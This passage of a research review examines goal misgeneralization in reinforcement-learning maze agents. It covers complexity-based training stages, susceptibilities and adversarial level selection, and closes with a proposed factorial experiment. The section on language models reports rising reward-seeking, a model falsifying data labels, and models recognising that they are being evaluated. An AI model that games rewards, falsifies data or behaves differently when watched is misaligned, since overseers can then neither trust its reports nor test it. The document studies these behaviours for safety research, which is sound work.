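n* / log n* = (complexity gap) / (regret gap).

The share of uniformly placed goals enters through the regret gap. In the team's empty 11 × 11 room, consider a mouse that heads for the top left corner and takes the cheese whenever it lies on a shortest route. This mouse loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is anywhere below or to the right of it, the mouse never gets there and earns nothing. Averaging the lost return over all placements, with a discount factor of 0.98, gives

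regret gap ≈ 0.62 × (share of uniformly placed goals).

The table uses a complexity gap of 202.5, the difference between the team's estimates for cheese-seeking and corner-seeking networks. It assumes that this gap is the same for every share.

| Regret gap | Share of uniformly placed goals | n* | Uniformly placed goals among the n* episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 60% | about 4,600 | about 2,700 |
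| 0.05 | 8% | about 43,000 | about 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 1.6% | about 250,000 | about 4,000 |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not a forecast of training time. Under the formula, when counterexamples are rarer, the simple proxy stays favoured for longer, and the number of counterexamples needed rises only slowly.

### Three stages in an empty room

Elliott and colleagues looked for a similar sequence in networks trained with REINFORCE. They varied the share of uniformly placed goals from 0.4 to 0.7 and the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 seeds per setting. Each update used 9,600 episodes of up to 64 steps, and a full run had 8,138 updates, or about 5 billion steps.

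The paper examines a share of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98 most closely. At that share, the cheese is in the corner in just over 40 percent of episodes. A figure caption gives the frequency as about a third, which would fit a share of about 0.67.

The agents tended to stay with one policy for a long time, then switch fairly quickly to another. The team counted a policy as being in a stage when its distance from the idealized version was below 15 percent of the maximum. In 23 of 25 runs at the closely examined setting, they found all three of these stages:

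| Stage | Behaviour | Mean complexity estimate | Regret of the idealized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 0.51 |
| Corner-seeking | Goes to the top left, through the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 126 | 0.37 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 0 |

Regret fell and complexity rose from each stage to the next, as the theory predicts. The regrets are calculated for perfect versions of the three policies, while the complexity estimates are averages over trained networks.

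The complexity estimate provides information beyond the regret. Elliott and colleagues plotted complexity against regret and rejected the hypothesis that the three stages lay on a straight line (p < 0.001). The overall size of the network's weights rose smoothly. The complexity estimate tended to drift down within each of the two later stages, as if the network were coming to store the same policy in simpler ways.

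In the January version, the team also estimated complexity using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where corner-seeking and cheese-seeking are both optimal and so have the same regret. The average estimate still rose from about 103 to 246 between the two stages, which suggests that the network's internal workings changed as well as its score. The evidence is fairly weak, because the later estimates had a standard deviation of 149, and the revised version also reports much more variation in this test than in the main one.

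In the January experiments, which used slightly different settings, agents skipped the corner-seeking stage when the share was 0.68 and the discount factor was 0.99, going directly from "up or left" to seeking the cheese. With a share of 0.47 and the same discount factor, some agents were still not seeking the cheese after 5 billion steps. The corner stage should also disappear when every goal is placed uniformly, since the corner is then no better than any other cell.

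### Discounting and training length

The discount factor had a large effect on how long the first stage lasted. The team fitted an equation for the number of updates before an agent moved from "up or left" to corner-seeking:

updates ≈ −180 + 688 × (share of uniformly placed goals) + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

The equation fits very well (R² = 0.993), with errors of at most 9.1 percent. At a share of 0.6, it gives about 740 updates for γ = 0.97, 990 for γ = 0.98 and 1,740 for γ = 0.99.

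Elliott and colleagues explain the direction of this effect by how much delay reduces the return. A mouse that chooses randomly between moving up and left wastes moves by bumping into walls. From the centre of the room, it takes about 12.5 steps on average to reach the corner, instead of 10. If the cheese is in the corner, this delay reduces the return by about 7 percent at γ = 0.97 but only 2.4 percent at γ = 0.99, so an agent with the higher γ gains less from improving.

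This explanation does not fit the free energy formula well. Corner-seeking also collects more of the uniformly placed cheese, and that advantage grows slightly with γ. At a share of 0.6, raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the total regret gap between the first two stages by only about 4 percent, but the fitted time rises by 76 percent.

The effect of the share is even harder to reconcile with the formula. Raising the share from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the regret gap between the first two stages from about 0.12 to 0.15, so if the complexity gap stays fixed, the formula predicts an earlier change. In the fitted equation, however, the change comes later, after about 1,060 updates instead of 850.

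Both trends would make sense if agents left the first stage mainly by learning to waste fewer moves on the way to cheese in the corner. With a higher γ, wasted moves reduce the return less, and a higher share makes episodes with cheese in the corner rarer. This is conjecture, but it would mean that early training depends on which improvement the gradient updates produce first, much as the commenter on the online post suggested.

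An agent's apparent goal depends on when training stops. If one of the January runs had ended after 2,000 updates, the resulting mouse would have competently gone to the corner. According to Elliott and colleagues, an early policy can be a different solution that later training replaces, rather than a rougher version of the final policy, as is commonly assumed.

The free energy formula may also help explain the longer runs in Cheese on a Dish, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that extra training helped less when distinguishing levels were rarer. The two explanations for this, a shrinking tolerance and a required number of distinguishing levels, are nearly equivalent under the formula, because the required number changes very little with α, the share of distinguishing levels. Cutting α by a factor of ten would then require slightly more than ten times as much training, which agrees with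 the diminishing returns. This agreement is only qualitative, because nobody has estimated the complexity gap in that environment.

### From the Bayesian learner to a trained network

Elliott and colleagues proved results about Bayesian learning, but the networks they observed learned by gradient steps. They call the relationship between the two kinds of learning an open problem. Wang and Murfet (2026), who use the same theory in *Patterning*, say that the match "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Their experiments support it in small supervised models. They used the Bayesian theory to derive changes to the training data, and those changes had the predicted effects under gradient training.

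In the empty room, real agents learn far more slowly than the formula predicts. At a share of 0.6, the formula predicts that cheese-seeking will overtake corner-seeking after about 4,600 episodes, less than half of the 9,600 in a single update. Real agents took hundreds of updates just to leave the first stage. The scale of the reward also affects the formula and the networks differently. Raising the reward for the cheese from 1 to 10 would multiply the regret gap by ten and lower n*. It would hardly affect the networks, because their optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradients.

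Elliott and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker hypothesis, that each sudden change in training has a counterpart in the Bayesian theory. Under this hypothesis, complexity should rise when an agent changes stage, and their estimates show this rise.

The theory predicts a corner-seeking stage with some estimates but not others. With the revised complexities and the regrets in the table, cheese-seeking overtakes corner-seeking at about 4,600 episodes, before corner-seeking would overtake "up or left" at about 6,100. The Bayesian learner would therefore go directly from "up or left" to cheese-seeking, although 23 of 25 networks did not. With the January estimates of 31, 107 and 562, the theory does predict a corner-seeking stage. The two versions used different training settings, and the estimates also depend on several tuning choices, such as how strongly to pull the parameters back. They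 seem good enough to rank the stages by complexity, but not to predict when one should replace another.

The mathematical argument is also incomplete. The formula holds near an optimal policy in this room because the room is deterministic. Near a local minimum that is not optimal, the proof needs an extra condition to ensure that the estimated regret behaves as it does near an optimum. The team has not verified this condition for "up or left" or corner-seeking, the two stages most important for the theory to cover. The formula also omits the prior, which can matter when n is small and could delay or remove a change of stage.

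A lack of exploration could also produce a long corner-seeking stage. REINFORCE learns only from moves the mouse makes, and the team's update rule has no entropy bonus to keep the mouse trying others. A corner-seeking mouse almost never moves right or down, so it is rarely rewarded for finding cheese in those directions. It could stay in this stage for a long time even if cheese-seeking were no more complex than corner-seeking. Adding an entropy bonus while keeping the levels and the network the same would test this. If the stage became much shorter, poor exploration would explain at least part of its length.

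## Choosing training levels to steer the learned goal

In principle, a designer could leave the reward, the network and the training algorithm alone and steer the agent towards the intended goal by choosing its levels. This claim rests on four premises:

1. Changing only the levels changes which goal the agent pursues.
2. A designer can predict the change before training the agent.
3. Steering works even when the designer does not know the proxy.
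4. It carries over to larger systems.

### Changing only the levels

Experiments support this premise for two features, the share of distinguishing levels and the size of the goal region. No equivalent experiment has yet tested the number of levels or their openness.

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from inside the networks. The team returned to the empty 11 × 11 room and found that certain directions become special in a trained network. On average, editing the network's activations was less effective at turning the mouse away from these directions than from others. When the team changed the training distribution, different directions tended to become special. After another change to the distribution, the team concluded that the starting states that stood out in the first stage of training help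 cause the later switch from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking.

However, agents developed a similar structure even when trained on levels with uniformly placed goals, which favoured no direction. The team calls this spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which small chance differences grow into a lasting preference. Training levels can therefore bias the structure a network develops without fully determining it.

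### Predicting the goal before training

The share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent the failure varies between tasks, so a designer needs a model of what the agent will learn.

Brown and Young's latent-variable model comes closest to what a level designer needs, but a designer could not use it as it stands. Its inputs are colours and shapes, and it does not represent where or how often a goal appears.

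One possible extension is to treat "in the corner" as another feature. Cheese in its usual place would then have two features, cheese and corner. In the other levels, the empty corner would act as a distractor. If all values start at zero and the entropy term is left out, the model's equations give the corner an average push per level of

(1 − α) × 1/4 − α × 1/9.

The positive term comes from levels with the cheese in the corner, and the negative term from levels where the corner competes with the cheese. The corner therefore gains value at first whenever α is below 9/13, or about 69 percent. Once the mouse reliably collects the cheese in the corner, the positive term shrinks towards zero and the corner starts to lose value. The extended model would produce a mouse that goes to the corner early in training and to the cheese later, as the mice in the empty room did. This is only a sketch,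 and predicting how long the corner stage lasts would require measuring how strongly agents learn each feature.

Susceptibilities could provide a more general method. A susceptibility measures how the complexity of one part of a trained network would respond if a particular starting state became slightly more common. If Λ is the current distribution of starting states, the altered distribution is

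Λₕ = (1 − h) × Λ + h × (always start in state s).

The susceptibility is approximately how fast that part's local learning coefficient changes as h rises from zero. A positive value means that more starts in state s would make the part more complex.

Elliott and colleagues estimate susceptibilities without retraining the agent. They generate many slightly altered copies of the trained network and measure each copy's regret on the usual levels and its regret when the mouse starts in state s. They then calculate the susceptibility from how the two regrets vary together across the copies.

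The team measured susceptibilities in six parts of the network. During the "up or left" and corner-seeking stages, states had the largest susceptibilities when the cheese was above the mouse, to its left, or both. States with the cheese in other directions had susceptibilities near zero and became important only during the switch to cheese-seeking. One would expect this if the corner-seeking network had little machinery for going anywhere else.

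Wang and Murfet propose patterning, which reverses the calculation. The designer picks a desired change in the network and solves for the change in the training data that should produce it. If levels with the cheese below the mouse had a susceptibility of 40 for some layer, shifting 5 percent of training to these levels should raise the layer's complexity by about 2. A designer who wanted to raise it by 10 should therefore need to shift 25 percent.

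This proposal is not yet a method for choosing goals. The calculation holds only for tiny changes in the levels, but the agent switches abruptly from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese, so a designer cannot safely extrapolate from a small shift to one of 25 percent. The calculation also requires measurements from a trained network. A designer could take these during the corner-seeking stage and adjust the remaining levels, but that would correct the goal during training rather than predict it beforehand.

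To infer the agent's goal from its complexity, the designer would also need to know which internal change corresponds to seeking the cheese, and that may depend on the agent's history. Elliott and colleagues compared agents that had passed through a stage with agents that had skipped it, and found that the susceptibilities at the end of training still reflected when these changes had occurred.

Elliott and colleagues' proof of the free energy formula allows the policy that gathers experience to change, but it assumes a fixed distribution of starting states. It therefore does not directly cover training in which the level distribution keeps changing, as it did in the most successful attempts at steering.

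### When the designer does not know the proxy

To raise α deliberately, a designer has to know which levels are distinguishing, and therefore what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this requirement with unsupervised environment design, in which an automatic adversary repeatedly selects levels where the agent's regret is high. A mouse that stays in the corner has high regret on levels where it could have reached cheese elsewhere, so the adversary can find those levels without a description of the corner.

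The ideal version of this training has an exact objective. Let G(π; Λ) be the regret of policy π on level distribution Λ. The adversary picks the distribution that makes this regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)].

This objective is minimax expected regret. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest attainable. On every deployment distribution drawn from the same space of levels, the return of such a policy is within ε of the best possible. The proof takes three steps:

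1. The adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment is at most its worst-case regret.
2. By assumption, its worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest attainable.
3. The lowest attainable worst-case regret is zero. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in all of them, and that policy has no regret whatever the adversary picks.

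Together these limit deployment regret to at most ε. The argument doesn't depend on what the proxy is, so the guarantee covers even proxies nobody has thought of. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee when levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare.

But the theorem replaces the problem of rare levels with a harder training problem, because a tolerance of 0.01 is much stricter here than in ordinary training. The adversary can put all its weight on the worst level, so the policy must come within 0.01 of the best return in *every* level. A mouse that always missed the cheese in one maze out of a million would not meet this standard, even though its average loss would be about a millionth. The isolated blind spots in the heatmaps suggest that many real agents fall far short of it.

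The team also proves weaker versions of the guarantee. If the adversary finds only an approximately worst distribution, the bound loosens in proportion to the adversary's error. If the agent sees only part of the level, there may be no policy that acts optimally on every level, so the bound must include the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can attain.

Having the adversary maximize regret, rather than minimize return, keeps it from favoring mazes that no policy can solve. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns zero. An adversary that minimizes return could choose that maze against any mouse, and a corner-seeker would then score as well in the worst case as a cheese-seeker. Regret in the same maze is also zero, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by selecting it.

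### Replaying and editing levels

Real adversaries cannot search every possible level distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods, both with PPO. The simpler one is a robust form of prioritized level replay:

1. The adversary keeps a buffer of a fixed number of levels, each with an estimate of the agent's regret.
2. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the ordinary training mixture and estimates the current policy's regret on them.
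3. In the other rounds, it draws levels from the buffer. The agent trains on these levels, and the adversary updates their regret estimates.
4. The levels with the highest estimated regret stay in the buffer, and the rest drop out.

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 mazes, α is 1 percent and the mouse always stays in the corner. Of the first 100,000 new mazes the adversary scores, about 1,000 have cheese outside the corner, enough to fill the buffer. Nearly every maze the mouse trains on then penalizes the proxy. As the mouse learns to reach the cheese, regret in these mazes falls and others can take their place.

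This method can replay only mazes the generator has already produced. At α = 0.001 percent, 100,000 mazes would contain one distinguishing maze on average.

The second method, ACCEL, adds level editing. After the agent trains on levels from the buffer, the adversary randomly changes copies of them and estimates the regret on the edited levels. One rare counterexample can therefore lead to many similar levels. Editing could also make it harder for a mouse to memorize a few replayed mazes as exceptions, since it keeps encountering variations of the same situation. In the main experiments, the team restricted the edits so that they never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one or the reverse.

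### Estimating regret

The adversary also needs to know how much better the agent could have done. The team compared two estimators:

max-latest = (highest return ever earned in the level) − (current average return)

oracle-latest = (highest possible return in the level) − (current average return)

The oracle calculates the highest possible return exactly by solving the maze with a graph algorithm. Max-latest doesn't need a solver, but it depends on the agent having succeeded in the level at least once.

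In a maze with the cheese ten steps away, the best possible return is about 0.991. A mouse that always stays in the corner earns zero, so the oracle estimates a regret of about 0.991. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, max-latest gives 0 − 0 = 0, and the adversary treats the maze as already mastered. If the mouse once reached the cheese by chance at step 50, the estimate is about 0.952. Max-latest can therefore miss a distinguishing level because the mouse has never reached the cheese there, which is also why PPO has trouble learning from that level.

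### How well the adversaries worked

In Cheese in the Corner with α at 1 percent, agents trained with either adversary and either estimator learned to go to the cheese, while domain randomization still failed. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to 0.001 percent. Prioritized replay with max-latest was the least robust adversarial method overall.

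Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded which levels the adversaries chose. In almost every case, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than the training mixture produced them, which supports the proposed mechanism. They chose fewer such levels as α fell, and below some share, each method stopped preventing the failure.

Keys and Chests was the exception. The adversaries using max-latest did not favour distinguishing levels there, and agents trained by ACCEL did worse than those trained by domain randomization. The distinguishing levels have only three chests instead of ten, so an agent seldom earns a high return in them by luck. The highest return recorded for such a level therefore stays low, and max-latest underestimates how much better the agent could do. The team suggests that ACCEL's greater flexibility was a disadvantage here, because biased estimates misdirected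 it more than they misdirected prioritized replay.

The strongest results thus depend on an oracle that computes the best possible return. Such an oracle is easy to build for a maze but unavailable for most tasks, and computing the best return can be as hard as the problem the agent is meant to solve. Designers who use an oracle need to know the true goal, but they don't need to know the proxy.

When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels (α = 0), neither adversary had any to amplify under the restricted edits. In further experiments, ACCEL could prevent the failure even at α = 0 if the edits could create distinguishing levels, which in Cheese in the Corner means moving the cheese. A designer can include such an edit without suspecting that the mouse might learn to seek the corner, but has to realize that the cheese's position should be able to change. Using the adversary therefore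 requires the designer to list everything about a level that might vary, though not to identify the proxy.

### When suitable levels or rewards are missing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their approach assumes that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

In a maze, the assumption about rewards gets less scrutiny than it deserves. A designer usually checks a reward function on typical situations, but the adversary concentrates training on unusual ones. Suppose a bug rewarded the mouse for bumping into one particular wall that appears in one maze out of 10,000. Under domain randomization, the bug would hardly matter. But if the bug gave more reward than the cheese, a mouse that correctly went for the cheese would have high regret in that maze, so the adversary would replay the maze until the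 mouse learned to bump into the wall. The team recognizes that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases and suggests treating the true goal as uncertain there, but leaves the method to future work.

If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, changing the mix of training levels cannot help. One alternative is to influence the agent's inductive bias, which Starace tried in 2023 by giving agents natural-language descriptions of the task. Another is to let the agent ask for help. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues studied agents that try to detect when a situation is unfamiliar and can then accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action.

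Whether asking for help is worthwhile depends on how common the failures are. Suppose that asking reduces the mouse's reward by 0.05, and that a corner-seeking mouse without help loses 0.99 in every distinguishing level. If the expert's advice prevents the whole loss, asking in every level raises the average reward when more than about 5 percent of levels are distinguishing. When such levels are rarer, the mouse should ask only in the mazes where it would otherwise fail, so it has to recognize them.

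The agents that most need help may have difficulty recognizing when to ask for it. If a mouse has always found cheese in the corner, its network may barely respond to cheese anywhere else. A maze with cheese in the middle could then produce much the same activations as a familiar one, and the mouse would walk to the corner without asking for help. A separate detector that compares the image with past training levels might do better, though it could also flag harmless changes.

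### From mazes to language models

A similar ambiguity arises when companies train large language models by reinforcement learning, because doing what the designers intended and doing whatever the grader seems to reward can produce the same answers in training. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes a July 2026 study that found that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. The general problem therefore appears in larger systems, but this does not show that a designer can solve it by adjusting something like α.

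Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for quantifying the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced the method in December 2026 and tested it on different training pipelines and language models. It is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads with measurements, so that developers can address the cause.

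In the maze, going to the corner would be a trait, and its rate would be the share of episodes in which the mouse goes there. The pressure on this trait would probably be positive early in training, when going to the corner earns more reward than wandering, and negative once the mouse starts finding cheese elsewhere. By measuring this pressure, an experimenter would learn which episodes were sustaining the proxy.

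How often an agent shows a trait in training may not identify its goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that seeks corners and one that seeks cheese will both go there every time. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need episodes in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Measuring a pressure also doesn't show which new training tasks would reverse it.

Some of what makes steering feasible in mazes has no obvious counterpart in language models. A program can check whether the cheese is in the corner, but no simple rule can determine whether the honest answer to a request for legal advice differs from the one that would please the user. The best possible return on such a request is unknown, so regret can't be calculated exactly, and the grader that supplies the reward may be wrong. The mouse also starts from random parameters, whereas a language model has learned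 many behaviours from text before reinforcement learning begins, so changing its training tasks will often strengthen or weaken an existing tendency instead of determining which one forms.

The result is also harder to test in a language model. Moving the cheese in a maze shows fairly directly what the mouse will do, but a language model may recognize that it is being tested. When Apollo Research evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in only 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in 41 to 51 percent of samples that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

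The choice of training scenarios can still have broad effects. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the traits improved in subject areas left out of training, and so did scores on alignment benchmarks. Other models gave much weaker results. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room for improvement. The training targeted the desired traits directly, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the scenarios the way the maze sweeps isolate the effect of the levels.

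Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that adversarial selection should improve with scale, because more capable systems should also make adversaries that are better at finding or inventing the rare situations in which an agent pursues the wrong goal. That seems plausible for the search. The argument is weaker for the estimate of regret, since a capable adversary with a faulty estimate can select the wrong levels more efficiently, as ACCEL did in Keys and Chests. Applying the method to language models remains a proposal, and the maze results cannot establish whether it would work.

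### An experiment that crosses four features

Existing sweeps in small mazes mostly change one feature at a time, so they cannot show whether, for example, a wide goal region matters only when distinguishing levels are common. A factorial experiment, which trains agents on every combination of settings, could test for such interactions. Cheese in the Corner would suit this experiment well, with the usual 13 × 13 grid, PPO and 200 million training steps per agent.

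| Feature | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | 1% | 10% |
| Goal region in those levels | 5 × 5 block at the top left | Whole maze |
| Level-set size | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Layout openness | No loops | 30 loops |

Crossing these gives 16 combinations. Every training set should contain exactly its nominal share of distinguishing mazes, so that chance does not give some agents more of them than others. The sets would then have 10, 100 or 1,000 different distinguishing mazes. Sets of 1,000 mazes at α = 10 percent and sets of 10,000 mazes at α = 1 percent would both have 100. Comparing these two would help show whether agents need a large share of distinguishing mazes or a large number of different ones.

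To change openness without changing the number of walls, the experimenter could start from a maze without loops, which on this grid has 97 open cells and 72 walls. Moving walls one at a time, without blocking the corner or cutting off any open cell, would create loops. The experimenter should choose starting cells so that the two layouts have the same average distance to the cheese and the same average distance to the corner.

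All the agents should face the same new test mazes, half with no loops and half with 30. If each agent were tested only on its own kind of layout, an open room could make a corner-seeker look better by letting it run into the cheese more often. The cheese should lie outside the 5 × 5 block, in cells that no training set used. No shortest route to the cheese should pass through the corner, and no shortest route to the corner should pass through the cheese. For each agent, the experimenter would count how often it reached the cheese first, reached the corner first, or reached neither.

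Some further tests would help interpret these counts:

- Making the cheese invisible would show how often each mouse finds it by accident.
- Putting the cheese in the corner of new mazes would show whether the mouse can navigate at all.
- Returning the mouse to the distinguishing mazes from its training set would reveal whether it had memorized them as exceptions.

The experiment also needs agents trained at α = 0 and α = 100 percent for each combination of level-set size and openness, which adds eight settings. The agents at 0 percent would show how strong the proxy becomes when following it loses no reward, and those at 100 percent would show how well a mouse can do with that number and type of maze.

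Ten seeds for each of the 24 settings make 240 runs, each of which should have its own level set and starting weights. Ten extra runs in one borderline setting, all sharing a single level set, would help separate variation due to the levels from variation due to the network. The 250 runs would take 50 billion steps, about as many as ten of the full runs in the empty room. The experimenter should save and test each agent every 20 million steps, because a mouse that seeks the corner halfway through training may seek the cheese by the end.

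Ten seeds should be enough to detect large effects. Suppose the share of test mazes in which a mouse goes to the cheese varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The main design, with 160 agents, would then have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point difference due to one feature. An interaction, where one feature's effect depends on another, would have to be about 18 points to be detected with the same probability. If the agents split into pure corner-seekers and pure cheese-seekers, the variation would be larger and the experiment would need more seeds.

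The experimenter could also test how well the results predict the behavior of new agents. They would fit a statistical model to the results from the 16 combinations and forecast how agents would behave with 3 percent distinguishing levels, a 9 × 9 goal region, 3,000 mazes and 15 loops. They would publish the forecast before training those agents.
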